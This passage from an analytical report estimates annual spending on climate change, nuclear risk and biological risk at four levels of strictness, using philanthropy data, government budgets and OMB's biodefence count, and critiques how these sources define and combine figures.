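Mitigation received $1,907 billion in 2024, adaptation $64 billion, and projects that serve both aims $36 billion. Mitigation, such as building wind farms, slows warming, while adaptation, such as building sea walls, limits the damage it causes, so the value of another dollar spent on one is a poor guide to the value of another dollar spent on the other. A combined figure would also obscure how little goes to adaptation, which is only about 3% of the total.

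The gap between mitigation and adaptation spending is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Public funders usually count the whole cost of a mitigation project, but for adaptation they count only the parts of a project that help people adapt. A $100 million solar farm counts in full, while a $100 million road that includes $5 million of drainage for heavier rain counts as $5 million. On the four-level scale, the adaptation figure is close to level 3 and the mitigation figure is mostly at level 4.

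Much adaptation also goes unrecorded. Someone who strengthens a roof may think of it as maintenance, and whether the work counts as adaptation depends on the local climate. Abraham and colleagues provisionally estimate spending on household products that very likely serve as adaptation at $17–25 billion a year, none of which is included in the recorded $64 billion. The recorded total also depends heavily on a few large payers. The China Development Bank, for example, provided 87% of the $11.4 billion that national development banks provided within their own countries.

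For 2024 only, Abraham and colleagues also counted $5.4 billion as adaptation finance that they would previously have listed under projects serving both aims. Without that change, adaptation finance would have been about $59 billion.

### Building the narrower levels

The figure for level 1 comes from ClimateWorks, a foundation that tracks climate giving. Its *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7–18.4 billion to mitigation in 2024, about 2.1% of all philanthropy worldwide. This replaces the $9–15 billion for 2023 that Coefficient Giving used. In Packard Foundation's *In conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*, Mountford, who leads ClimateWorks, says foundations gave $6 billion of the 2024 total. Individuals therefore gave between $5.7 billion and $12.4 billion, and nearly all the uncertainty is in this individual giving. Mountford adds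 that early signs suggest giving held steady or rose in 2025.

Foundation funding has grown fast. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2024* (2024) recorded $1.7 billion for 2019 and $4.8 billion for 2023. ClimateWorks' *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* puts the subsequent rise to $6 billion at 30%, but an increase from $4.8 billion would be 25%. The difference is presumably due to rounding or a revision to the 2023 figure.

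Total philanthropic spending on climate adaptation is harder to estimate. AgFunderNews' *‘Philanthropy can’t do it alone’ says Gates Foundation* reports that it grew by 120% between 2021 and 2024, but that doesn't give the amount. The same article reports that the Gates Foundation committed $1.4 billion to smallholder farmers between 2022 and 2025, or about $350 million a year, so the annual total is probably at least a few hundred million dollars.

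The obvious addition at level 2 is public research on clean energy. IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) estimates that in 2025 governments spent $55 billion on research and development for all energy, not only clean energy. This was 2% less than the year before, which implies about $56 billion in 2024. GreenTech Lead's *IEA highlights steady growth in global public investment in clean energy innovation* (2025) gives $26.8 billion as clean energy funding for IEA member countries in 2024, but the database behind it, IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets* (2026), also includes fossil fuels.

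An earlier edition of the innovation report found that efficiency, nuclear and renewables received nearly 60% of IEA members' public energy research money. Applying that share to the world total gives a rough estimate of about $34 billion for clean energy research in 2024. This is too low if batteries and hydrogen should count, and could be too high if countries outside IEA spend a larger share on fossil fuels. State-owned companies account for much of China's research spending, and IEA has to estimate the American figure from public sources, according to its *A critical driver of energy progress*.

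Multilateral climate funds, which exist to pay for climate projects, provided another $3.4 billion, some of it for adaptation. With philanthropy and clean research, that brings level 2 to $49–56 billion. Adding every grant in Abraham and colleagues' total, including some for adaptation, would raise it to about $185 billion. A stricter analyst could exclude clean research as not mainly about climate, since 80% of energy specialists in an IEA survey put energy security among the top three drivers of innovation, ahead of emissions. That would lower level 2 to $15–22 billion.

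For level 3, one way to decide how much of a mixed-purpose investment to count is to use its incremental cost. IEA's figures for transport and for end uses in buildings and industry, which are largely calculated this way, come to $730 billion. Adding about $50 billion from level 2 gives $780 billion if clean power counts for nothing. One could argue that it should, because clean power is often the cheaper option. Abraham and colleagues cite a finding that large solar plants were 41% cheaper than the cheapest fossil alternative in 2024. But that finding probably reflects costs over a plant's whole life, whereas the $730 billion reflects purchase prices, and a solar farm may still cost more to build than a gas plant. If we guess that half of IEA's renewable and storage investment should be attributed to climate, the total rises to about $1.2 trillion. Subtracting what buyers later save on fuel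 would lower the total, perhaps by a great deal.

Level 4 for mitigation starts from the $1,907 billion. Adding nuclear power, all grid investment, public clean research, philanthropy and a provisional $102 billion for metro systems would bring the total to about $2.5 trillion. The total excludes company research on energy, $160 billion in 2024, because equipment prices already include its cost.

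In the table, the $36 billion for projects that serve both aims is in neither column.

| Level | Mitigation | Adaptation | Year | Main sources | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: dedicated philanthropy | $11.7–18.4 billion | At least a few hundred million dollars | 2024 | ClimateWorks; AgFunderNews | Medium for mitigation, low for adaptation |
| Level 2: dedicated spending | $49–56 billion, or about $185 billion with all grants | No separate figure | 2024, with an earlier clean share for research | ClimateWorks; IEA; Abraham and colleagues | Low, because main purpose is often unclear |
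| Level 3: apportioned spending | $0.8–1.2 trillion | $64–89 billion, the upper end with household products | 2024 | Abraham and colleagues, including their IEA figures | Low for mitigation, medium for adaptation |
| Level 4: all relevant spending | $1.9–2.5 trillion | More than level 3, by an unknown amount | 2024 | Abraham and colleagues; IEA; ClimateWorks | Medium for mitigation, very low for adaptation |

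## Counting spending on nuclear risk

Private donors give little to reduce nuclear risk, while governments spend billions on it. The nuclear total is about a hundred times larger at level 2 than at level 1, whereas the climate total is three or four times larger. Weapons budgets are far larger still, and experts disagree about whether they make nuclear war more or less likely.

### Private grants

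Most estimates of nuclear philanthropy trace back to a database that the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of foundations, keeps with Candid, which collects data on grants. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) used this database to estimate that private funders gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues. About $15 million of this came from the MacArthur Foundation, which gave that much a year on average from 2014 to 2020.

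MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to leave the field. It set aside a final $30 million for 2021 to 2023, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. The often-quoted figure of about $30 million a year comes from subtracting MacArthur's usual $15 million from $47 million, which leaves $32 million. The figure appears in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a 2023 guide by an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* relies on Founders Pledge, and gives $30 million in its summary but $35 million further down. Founders Pledge relied on Toma's analysis, which one of its funds had helped to pay for. The three sources therefore amount to one estimate, made by subtraction rather than by counting what funders gave after MacArthur left.

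Toma expected the total to fall by only about $5 million, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, planned to give around $10 million a year. Much of that money was to come from the foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in late 2022. After the collapse, Longview had only about $500,000 for nuclear work in 2023, according to Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours.

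The yearly totals also vary a great deal. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, lists these figures from the same database:

| Year | Private grants for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

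The average for 2016 to 2020 is $57 million. An average of $47 million from 2014 would mean that funders gave only about $22 million a year in 2014 and 2015, unless someone revised the data between the two calculations. The 2018 peak probably reflects multi-year grants that the database records all at once. Giving What We Can's *Improving nuclear security* puts MacArthur's grants that year at $36 million, more than a third of what the foundation gave from 2015 to 2020. The 2021 figure may be too low, because funders often report their grants late.

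An earlier 80,000 Hours profile gave $57–190 million for 2021. Even the low end is twice the database's total for that year. The profile's figure may include donors other than foundations. GiveWell's *Nuclear Security*, an older review, noted that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the field's largest non-profits, had a budget of $17–18 million and did not get most of it from foundations. The profile may also use a looser definition of nuclear work. The database's nuclear category has included a US government agency's funding for the storage of spent reactor fuel, which has very little to do with nuclear war. Including grants like that one makes the total much larger.

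A stricter definition would shrink the total. Giving What We Can says much of the private money goes to countering nuclear terrorism and keeping weapons from hostile states, rather than preventing full-scale war. Both kinds of work count here, because nuclear risk includes terrorism, but a donor who worries only about war between great powers would count far less. For example, Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give $1–4 million a year to backchannel diplomacy involving the United States, meaning unofficial talks between current, former and likely future officials of rival powers.

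For the years after 2021, the best information comes from individual funders. The largest recent announcement is a $10.2 million fund that Carnegie Corporation of New York, another long-standing nuclear funder, set up with other donors in April 2025. It was to run for two years at first (Persbo and Seyle, 2025, *Reclaiming Relevance*). According to Carnegie, the fund received nearly 500 applications in its first round and gave 12 projects a total of $5.44 million. Demand for funding was therefore high, although we can't tell from these figures how many of the rejected projects were good. A second round opened in April 2026.

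Founders Pledge and Longview are both members of this fund, so adding it to its members' reported giving would count some money twice. Some of the members' other money goes to non-nuclear risks. For example, the $1.67 million in Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) covers nuclear, biological and AI risks.

Level 1 spending is roughly $20–50 million a year. The low end is roughly the $27 million recorded for 2021, minus about $10 million for MacArthur's final grants, plus $5 million a year for the new fund. The high end is the $32 million left after MacArthur's exit, plus $18 million for an organisation like the Nuclear Threat Initiative, whose money mostly comes from elsewhere.

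### MacArthur's share and its reasons for leaving

Sources give MacArthur's share of nuclear philanthropy as either about a third or 45%. The first figure is $15 million out of $47 million, or 32%. People in the field say the second comes from MacArthur itself and is its share of philanthropic funding for civil society groups that work on nuclear issues, mainly in the United States.

The 45% may refer to a narrower field, a single year or both. In 2018, MacArthur's $36 million was 44% of Giving What We Can's total of $81 million. If MacArthur's usual $15 million was 45% of the field, the field received only about $33 million, and MacArthur's exit left $18 million instead of $32 million. Applying the 45% to the $47 million total would overstate MacArthur's average giving, at $21 million a year instead of the roughly $17 million that the foundation's own totals imply.

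Low spending is a better sign of opportunity if funders left for bad reasons, so it matters why MacArthur stopped. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) assessed the programme for the foundation. By June 2020 the programme had made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to help end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons and eliminate the stockpiles. The evaluators found that grantees had produced credible policy proposals and kept rival governments talking. But they saw no clear path to the programme's larger goals, which included an international agreement on these materials by 2030.

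This is evidence that one very ambitious goal was hard to reach while the United States was withdrawing from nuclear agreements. It is much weaker evidence against more modest work, such as keeping communication channels open, which the evaluators thought had gone fairly well. MacArthur also had a new president who was reviewing its priorities. The exit is probably some evidence about tractability, but not enough to conclude that the remaining opportunities are poor.

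### Official programmes

At level 2, the largest item with a known budget is the part of the US National Nuclear Security Administration that works on non-proliferation, counterterrorism and emergency response. A profile by 80,000 Hours puts its budget at about $2.5 billion. Most of the agency's $25 billion budget goes to modernising weapons, so counting all of it would overstate prevention spending tenfold. The profile also lists several other budgets from around 2024.

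| Programme | Annual budget | How much belongs at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| US non-proliferation, counterterrorism and emergency response | $2.5 billion | All |
| US Defense Threat Reduction Agency | $1 billion | Part, because it also deals with chemical and biological weapons |
| US State Department's arms control bureau | $8 million | All |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization | $125 million | All |
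| International Atomic Energy Agency's work on safety, security and verification | €200 million | Part, because much of it concerns the safety of power stations |
| United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs | $10 million | Part, because it covers every kind of weapon |

The rows that count in full add up to $2.6 billion. Including everything in the table would give about $3.9 billion.

Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American programme that helped former Soviet states to secure and dismantle their weapons, is part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's $1 billion. Much of the programme's money now goes to biological threats, which is another reason not to count all of the agency's spending as nuclear. The programme also shows how level 1 money can lead to level 2 money. Philanthropists funded research before the programme began, and Giving What We Can considers that research probably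 the clearest case of private giving reducing nuclear risk.

The range of $2.6–3.9 billion is closer to a minimum than to a world total because, apart from the budgets of the international bodies, it includes only American ones. Britain, Canada and the European Union fund similar work, and Russia and China publish little about theirs. 80,000 Hours guesses that Russia and China spend less than the United States, though perhaps not much less. If each spent half of the American $2.5 billion, the total would rise to $5.1–6.4 billion.

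Very little of this money goes to preventing war between countries that already have nuclear weapons. The State Department's arms control bureau has about 0.3% of the budget for non-proliferation, counterterrorism and emergency response. Founders Pledge argues that preventing the largest wars should come first. It supposes that a terrorist attack might kill 100,000 people and an all-out war a billion, which would make preventing the war 10,000 times more valuable, all else being equal. But the two events may differ in how likely they are and how easily they can be prevented. Non-proliferation also makes nuclear war less likely by limiting the number of countries that could start one, so it should be counted even though terrorism kills fewer people.

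The loss of MacArthur's $15 million a year cut the money at level 1 by about a third and the money at level 2 by about half of 1%. The later section on which count should guide a donor discusses which of these percentages should matter more.

### Diplomacy, intelligence, early warning and weapons safety

Level 3 adds the share of spending on mixed-purpose programmes that lowers nuclear risk. For diplomacy, this would include the staff who negotiate arms limits, run hotlines between leaders and notify other countries of missile tests, but not the rest of the foreign ministry. In 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a research rocket for an American missile. Russia had been notified of the launch, but the notice had not reached the operators. One expert told 80,000 Hours that the incident was extremely unlikely to lead to war, but it is still a good example of a cheap notification system that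 needed to work better.

Spending on intelligence is harder to divide, because a satellite that photographs missile silos can be used both to check whether a country is keeping to a treaty and to plan an attack on the silos. An analyst might count the cost of the staff who verify treaties but leave out the satellite, since the government would want it anyway.

Reliable early warning gives leaders more time and fewer false alarms. In 1983, a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass on the warning. Spending to prevent errors like this belongs at level 3. But the same radars and satellites often also support ordinary military operations, so their cost is hard to divide. This dual use may also be dangerous, because an attack on them during a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear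 attack.

The clearest candidate is spending on the safety of the weapons themselves. In 1961, two nuclear bombs fell out of an American aircraft over North Carolina, and five of the six failsafes on one of them failed. The extra cost of better failsafes, locks and guards could count at level 3 without including the price of the bombs.

None of the sources above estimates these shares, so any total is a guess. To show how much the total could vary, we can take a percentage of what countries spend on their nuclear forces. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) puts this at $118.8 billion for 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026). If measures that make war or accidents less likely cost the equivalent of 1% to 10% of that, they add $1.2–11.9 billion. Together with level 2, this gives roughly $4–16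 billion.

80,000 Hours guesses that governments spend about $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, which falls inside this range. The agreement is weak evidence for either figure, since both are guesses and the range is wide.

### Weapons budgets and deterrence

ICAN's total covers all nine countries with nuclear weapons. The United States spent $69.2 billion, China $13.5 billion, Britain $12.6 billion, Russia $9.5 billion and France $7.7 billion, according to Al Bawaba's *$119 billion* (2026). That leaves about $6 billion for India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *Global nuclear weapons spending hit record high in 2025* reports that spending rose by nearly $17 billion in a year. It will probably keep rising. The US Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost about $946 billion between 2025 and 2034, an average of about $95 billion a year.

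Spending is a poor measure of how dangerous an arsenal is. Britain spent more on its nuclear weapons than Russia did in 2025, though it had a small fraction as many warheads.

Supporters of deterrence think this money prevents war, because a country that expects devastating retaliation won't attack. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Founders Pledge suggests that the current distribution of weapons may be one of the more stable ones, and that countries with smaller arsenals might target cities rather than enemy forces. Giving What We Can adds that cutting arsenals could make war more likely because a war would be less destructive.

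ICAN sees the arsenals as the danger and warns of a new arms race, which governments are preparing to sustain for decades. Deterrence depends on leaders who reason well and have accurate information, and the false alarms show they may not have that information. Larger arsenals would also make any war worse. More smoke from burning cities would raise the chance of a nuclear winter, in which soot blocks sunlight and causes famine, although researchers disagree about how severe this would be.

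The long absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems. 80,000 Hours collected estimates of the annual risk of some kind of nuclear war, and most are between 0.25% and 2.5%. If the risk were 1% every year, the world would still have about a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war. The record is therefore compatible with deterrence that works very well and with deterrence that fails about once a century.

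Even if deterrence works, more spending may not add to it. 80,000 Hours thinks a country that can already retaliate after an attack gains little from extra warheads. Some strategists disagree, because more varied weapons let a country respond to more kinds of attack, and a large arsenal could destroy more of an enemy's weapons before launch. But there is reason to doubt that governments choose weapons mainly to reduce risk. Jeffrey Lewis, a political scientist who works on arms control, told 80,000 Hours that competition between the US Navy, Army and Air Force affects American military spending far more than broader strategy does.

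The treatment of weapons budgets matters more than any other choice in the nuclear count:

| Treatment of weapons budgets | Nuclear total |
|---|---|
| Left out | $2.6–3.9 billion at level 2 |
| Added in full | $121–123 billion |
| Recorded separately | $2.6–3.9 billion at level 2, with $118.8 billion listed beside it |

Adding the weapons spending makes the total 31 to 47 times larger, which lowers the neglectedness score by about three points on 80,000 Hours' scale.

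Recording deterrence spending separately is the best option, even for someone who trusts deterrence. A new submarine may help to prevent war, but it leaves open nearly all the opportunities to improve hotlines or fund unofficial talks. Toma contrasts $42 million of philanthropy with the $63.4 billion a year that the US government was spending. That comparison fairly illustrates how much money donors are trying to influence, but it doesn't measure how crowded the work of reducing nuclear risk is.

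### How 80,000 Hours reached $1 billion

80,000 Hours used to estimate that the world spent $1–10 billion a year on nuclear risk, and now estimates about $1 billion. Both estimates start from roughly $10 billion and then apply a discount for quality, so the lower figure does not mean that spending fell.

The earlier profile put total spending at $10 billion or more, but lowered this to $1–10 billion because much of the money protected a single country or gave it an advantage over another, and some went on stopping the spread of weapons in ways unrelated to the worst wars. The current profile estimates $10 billion from the agency budgets above and a guess about the rest, then cuts this to $1 billion because governments concentrate on terrorism and proliferation and give little attention to preventing large-scale nuclear war. 80,000 Hours says it is extremely uncertain about the result. It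 adds that $1 billion is close to its quality-adjusted guess for pandemic prevention. If that resemblance influenced the estimate, we would learn very little from comparing the two.

Discounting spending for quality can be reasonable. If nine tenths of the money does nothing to prevent a large war, most opportunities to prevent one remain unfunded. But comparing a discounted figure with an undiscounted one is misleading. If two problems each receive $10 billion and only a tenth of each total is well spent, discounting only the first total makes the first problem look ten times more neglected, although the two are equally neglected.

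Comparing $1 billion for nuclear risk with $2 trillion for climate change would repeat this mistake on a larger scale, because the climate total includes the full price of solar panels that people bought to save money. An analyst who discounts spending for quality needs to apply the same test to all four risks. Under the consistency rule, tractability must then measure what well-spent money achieves.

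80,000 Hours makes a related mistake when it estimates that 20,000 people work on nuclear risk by dividing $1 billion by a salary of $50,000. Governments pay salaries out of the full $10 billion, and dividing that by $50,000 gives 200,000 people. The 20,000 figure is at best a guess at how many people do work that is relevant to the worst wars.

The totals below are therefore undiscounted. Level 4 would include the full cost of early warning systems, intelligence satellites and foreign ministries, but weapons would stay in the separate record. There is no good total for Level 4, although tens of billions of dollars is plausible.

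| Level | Annual spending | Year | Main sources | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: dedicated philanthropy | $20–50 million | 2021–2025 | Toma; Founders Pledge; Manifold | Low, because the yearly data end in 2021 |
| Level 2: dedicated spending | $2.6–3.9 billion, mostly American; perhaps $5–6 billion worldwide | About 2024 | 80,000 Hours | Medium for the United States, low for the world |
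| Level 3: apportioned spending | $4–16 billion | 2024–2025 | 80,000 Hours; ExchangeMonitor, with assumed shares of 1–10% | Very low |
| Level 4: all relevant spending | More than level 3, possibly tens of billions of dollars | No single year | No direct source | Very low |
| Separate record: nuclear weapons | $118.8 billion | 2025 | ExchangeMonitor, reporting ICAN's estimate | Medium for the amount, low for its effect on risk |

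## Counting spending on biological risk

The laboratories, vaccines and hospital beds that would help in a pandemic also help with ordinary disease. Most spending on biological risk therefore goes through mixed-purpose programmes, and estimates of the total differ mainly in how much of each programme they include. Researchers using different rules put American biodefence spending for 2014 at anything from $0.8 billion to $6.7 billion. The US government counted $12.1 billion for 2022. American budget figures below are for fiscal years, which begin in October of the previous calendar year.

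### The count that Congress ordered

For a long time, nobody in the US government added up its spending on biological risk. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, found that neither Congress nor the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, tracked it as a whole. Departments requested money separately, and several congressional subcommittees each decided on their own part, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense*.

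Congress tried to fix this with a law that took effect on 1 January 2021. The U.S. Code's *Biodefense analysis and budget submission* requires OMB to write one definition of biodefence for the whole government. Every year from 2023, OMB must also send Congress a count of biodefence spending by agency and function with the president's budget.

The first count, the Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (January 2023), came out about ten months after the budget it analysed. Departments began by listing every programme that advanced the national biodefence strategy or could be expected to, including preparation for natural pandemics as well as attacks. If a programme also had other aims, officials estimated what percentage of its money went to biodefence. They then split that amount equally among the functions the programme served, such as preparedness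 or surveillance.

If a third of a hypothetical $90 million surveillance network's work were attributed to pandemics, the network would add $30 million to the total. If it served surveillance, preparedness and response, an equal split would assign $10 million to each, even if nearly all the work was surveillance, but the total would stay the same.

This is a level 3 count, and the only official one for any of the four risks that covers a whole government's mixed-purpose programmes in this way. Its main weakness is that OMB published totals by department and by function but not by programme, so outsiders can't see which percentages officials chose or try others. OMB also concedes that its list of functions is dated, and that the functions overlap and don't reflect how agencies budget.

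| Department or agency ($ million) | 2022, enacted | 2023, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 8,237 | 6,689 |
| Defense | 1,315 | 1,720 |
| Agency for International Development | 1,156 | 1,217 |
| Agriculture | 527 | 593 |
| Homeland Security | 429 | 355 |
| All others | 391 | 699 |
| Total | 12,055 | 11,273 |

The 2022 column is better to use because Congress had approved that money, but it may be a little high for a normal year. OMB attributes the lower request for 2023 partly to the end of a COVID-19 surge and partly to multiyear projects whose entire cost came in 2022. The government has since closed the Agency for International Development, which accounted for almost a tenth of the total.

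Some of the agriculture money protects crops and livestock from diseases that people can't catch. *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs, 2026) treats threats to farming as part of biological risk, as OMB does. Someone interested only in human pandemics would leave out part of the agriculture money, but all of it together is less than 5% of the total.

The exclusions matter more. OMB left out classified programmes and the emergency money that Congress provided for COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. It also left out a request for $88.2 billion in mandatory funding, which would have been available over five years outside the usual annual budget. Spread evenly, the request would add about $17.6 billion a year and raise the 2023 total to $29 billion. But in May 2024 a full pandemic preparedness package was still "in congressional limbo", according to Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup*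 (2024). ASPR's *FY 2025 President’s Request* shows that the administration was by then asking for $20 billion instead.

No later edition of the count seems to be public, although the law requires one every year. Axios reported in 2024 that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense was still calling for a unified biodefence budget, which suggests that Congress did not yet have one it could use.

### How little of it is prevention

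OMB's breakdown by function covers the 2023 request:

| Function | $ million | Share of total | Share of categorised money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | 5,861 | 52% | 70% |
| Response | 1,209 | 11% | 14% |
| Surveillance and detection | 635 | 6% | 8% |
| Prevention | 264 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Recovery | 204 | 2% | 2% |
| Threat awareness | 200 | 2% | 2% |
| Mitigation | 1 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
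| Not categorised | 2,898 | 26% | Not included |

The summary at the front of OMB's document gives different percentages from the table. It lists preparedness, response and surveillance at about 90% of the money, which is roughly right if the uncategorised $2.9 billion is excluded. It lists prevention at 6%, which doesn't match the table whether or not that $2.9 billion is included. The table is the safer source because its rows add up to the stated total.

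The uncategorised money in the table is eleven times as large as the prevention money, so true spending on prevention could be anywhere from about $264 million to $3.2 billion. The equal split could make the prevention figure too high or too low. An older count by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, also put prevention's share low, at less than 2% of federal bioweapons-related funding since 2001. Its definitions differ from OMB's, so the two percentages don't show a trend.

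The figure of $264 million is too narrow a measure of what the United States spends on preventing pandemics, because OMB's categories put much of the work on vaccines and drugs under preparedness, and a good vaccine can stop a local outbreak from becoming a pandemic. Using $11.3 billion instead changes the score on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale by more than three points. The right figure depends on whether the donor wants only to prevent outbreaks or also to limit the harm from them.

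### The academic counts

Researchers at what was then the UPMC Center for Health Security counted biodefence money for years before OMB did. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, found $6.69 billion for civilian biodefence in the proposed budget for 2014. They read agencies' budget documents and asked officials about items the documents did not explain.

Only $835 million of this, or 12%, went to programmes intended solely to protect civilians from deliberate biological threats, such as BioWatch, which monitors the air in American cities for signs of an attack. The other $5.86 billion went to programmes that also had other aims. The Hospital Preparedness Program, for instance, helps hospitals cope with a sudden rush of patients after any kind of disaster.

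Sell and Watson counted these mixed-purpose programmes in full, whereas OMB would have counted only a share. If a quarter of the mixed money was for biodefence, the 2014 total would be $2.3 billion, and if half was, it would be $3.8 billion. But Sell and Watson left out money only for pandemic flu, general disaster programmes that did not mention biodefence, and military programmes with no civilian use. Their total is wider than OMB's in one respect and narrower in others, so the rise from $6.7 billion in 2014 to $12.1 billion in 2022 is a poor measure of how fast spending grew.

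Accounting can also make spending appear to grow in their yearly figures. In 2009, Congress gave Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines for use after an attack, $2.2 billion to spend over five years. Counting it all in 2009 brought that year's total to $8.2 billion, up from $5.5 billion in 2008. Without it, the 2009 total was $6.0 billion. Agencies also merged some biodefence programmes into larger budget lines, and the researchers had to count each whole line because they could no longer separate the biodefence part.

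For the 2015 budget, the researchers widened their count from civilian biodefence to health security, which also covers natural epidemics and chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. They then sorted each programme by its main focus and moved most of the mixed-purpose ones to a new group for programmes covering many hazards.

The proposed total for 2015 was $12.5 billion, of which $1.5 billion was biodefence and $7.7 billion was in the new group. Someone comparing headline totals with the previous year would think that spending had nearly doubled. Someone comparing the amounts labelled biodefence would think that it had fallen by more than three quarters. Neither happened. Figures for a single year, 2014, show what the regrouping did:

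| What counts as biodefence | US spending, 2014 |
|---|---|
| Programmes with no other aim | $835 million |
| Programmes mainly about biodefence | About $1.7 billion |
| All programmes with a significant biodefence element, at full cost | $6.69 billion |

The middle figure is an estimate of what Congress provided and the other two come from the president's request, but this matters little when the figures differ eightfold. Much of the gap between the first two rows comes from defence research and a new laboratory for animal diseases in Kansas.

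By 2017 the health security total was $12.9 billion, according to Watson and Watson. About 13% of it, or $1.6–1.7 billion, was for biosecurity programmes against bioterrorism, and 10% was for pandemic flu and emerging diseases. Another 20% was for radiological and nuclear threats and 3% for chemical ones. The rest, more than half, went to programmes that served several of these purposes.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* correctly describes its figure of almost $13 billion as the cost of American health security in 2017. The figure is too broad to use as a total for biological risk, because about $2.6 billion of it was for radiological and nuclear threats, including some non-proliferation work that also counts towards nuclear risk. Bioterrorism, pandemic flu and emerging diseases together come to about $3 billion, which is a reasonable level 2 figure for that year.

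The series continued at least until the 2019 budget, analysed in *Federal funding for health security in FY2019* (Watson, 2018). OMB's count is newer, but the academic count is easier to check because it names the programmes.

### Vaccines, drugs and stockpiles up to 2027

Budget figures for medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for emergencies, are more recent than either count. The main agency is the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the US health department. Its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), a plan for 2025 to 2029, puts the department's countermeasure funding at $6.7 billion in 2025.

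The largest part, $2.9 billion, went to research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). ASPR's development and purchasing programmes received $2.1 billion, and the national stockpile of drugs and supplies received $980 million. The total includes countermeasures for chemical and nuclear threats but leaves out the military's programmes, and it isn't an update of OMB's figure.

NIH's share is hard to estimate because NIH does not track pandemic preparedness as a category of research, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *President Trump’s Dangerous Pattern of Slashing Global Health Programs*. Counting the entire budget of NIH's infectious disease institute, which was $5.88 billion in 2020, instead of only its countermeasure work would roughly double NIH's contribution.

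For 2026, the plan again shows $6.7 billion, but this is what the president requested. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* shows that Congress provided $2.2 billion for the development and purchasing programmes, up from the $1.8 billion requested, and $1 billion for the stockpile, up from $750 million. If the other agencies received what the president requested for them, the 2026 total was about $7.3 billion. The gap between the request and what Congress provides can be much larger. Congress gave NIH as a whole $48.7 billion for 2026 after the administration had asked for $27.9 billion, according to BioCentury's *Spending law a rebuke to proposed White House biomedical cuts* (2026).

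That is a reason not to read too much into the 2027 request, which would cut ASPR's budget by $355 million to $3.3 billion. ASPR's table gives the same total for 2025 and 2026, but the stated cut is correct only if the 2026 total was about $3.7 billion.

Some of the individual changes are smaller or larger than they look. ASPR's main development programme would lose $396 million, but about $105 million of that is salaries moving to another budget line, so the real cut is about $290 million. The request would also end $240 million in grants for hospital preparedness. The "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" line would grow from $10 million to $327 million, but most of the increase appears to be for making ordinary medicines and their ingredients in the United States. That could help in a pandemic, but it would help just as much in a trade dispute, and an analyst who relied on the line's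 name would count all of it as spending on biological risk.

The countermeasure plan also estimates that agencies need $53.5 billion for 2027 to 2029, while flat funding would give them $20 billion, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*. The estimated need comes to almost $18 billion a year, 2.7 times what the agencies received in 2025. ASPR says it calculated the need without considering competing priorities, and the figure is not a forecast of spending.

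### Spending outside the United States

According to *Anthrax revisited*, many wealthy countries followed the United States in preparing for biological attacks after the anthrax letters of 2001, but with budgets orders of magnitude smaller. That is probably a fair description of defences against bioterrorism, but it understates spending on pandemics since COVID-19. The European Union, for example, set up a health emergency authority in 2021 with a planned budget of €6 billion for 2022 to 2027, or about €1 billion a year.

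The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries. It awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, or about $440 million a year. Its whole purpose is to prepare for pandemics, so the money belongs at level 2. Governments provide most of it, so adding their contributions to the fund's grants would count most of the money twice.

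The World Health Organization's spending is harder to classify because only part of it concerns emergencies. Its member states approved a core budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027 together, which also covers work on areas such as tobacco and childbirth. If a quarter of that budget counts towards biological risk, which is a guess, the organisation adds about $0.5 billion a year at level 3.

American spending abroad shows how much the choice of year can matter. KFF's *The US Government and Global Health Security* puts the main programmes at $390 million in 2006 and $402 million in 2017. In 2015, Congress added $1 billion because of Ebola. A comparison using that year would make this work look more than three times as well funded as it usually was.

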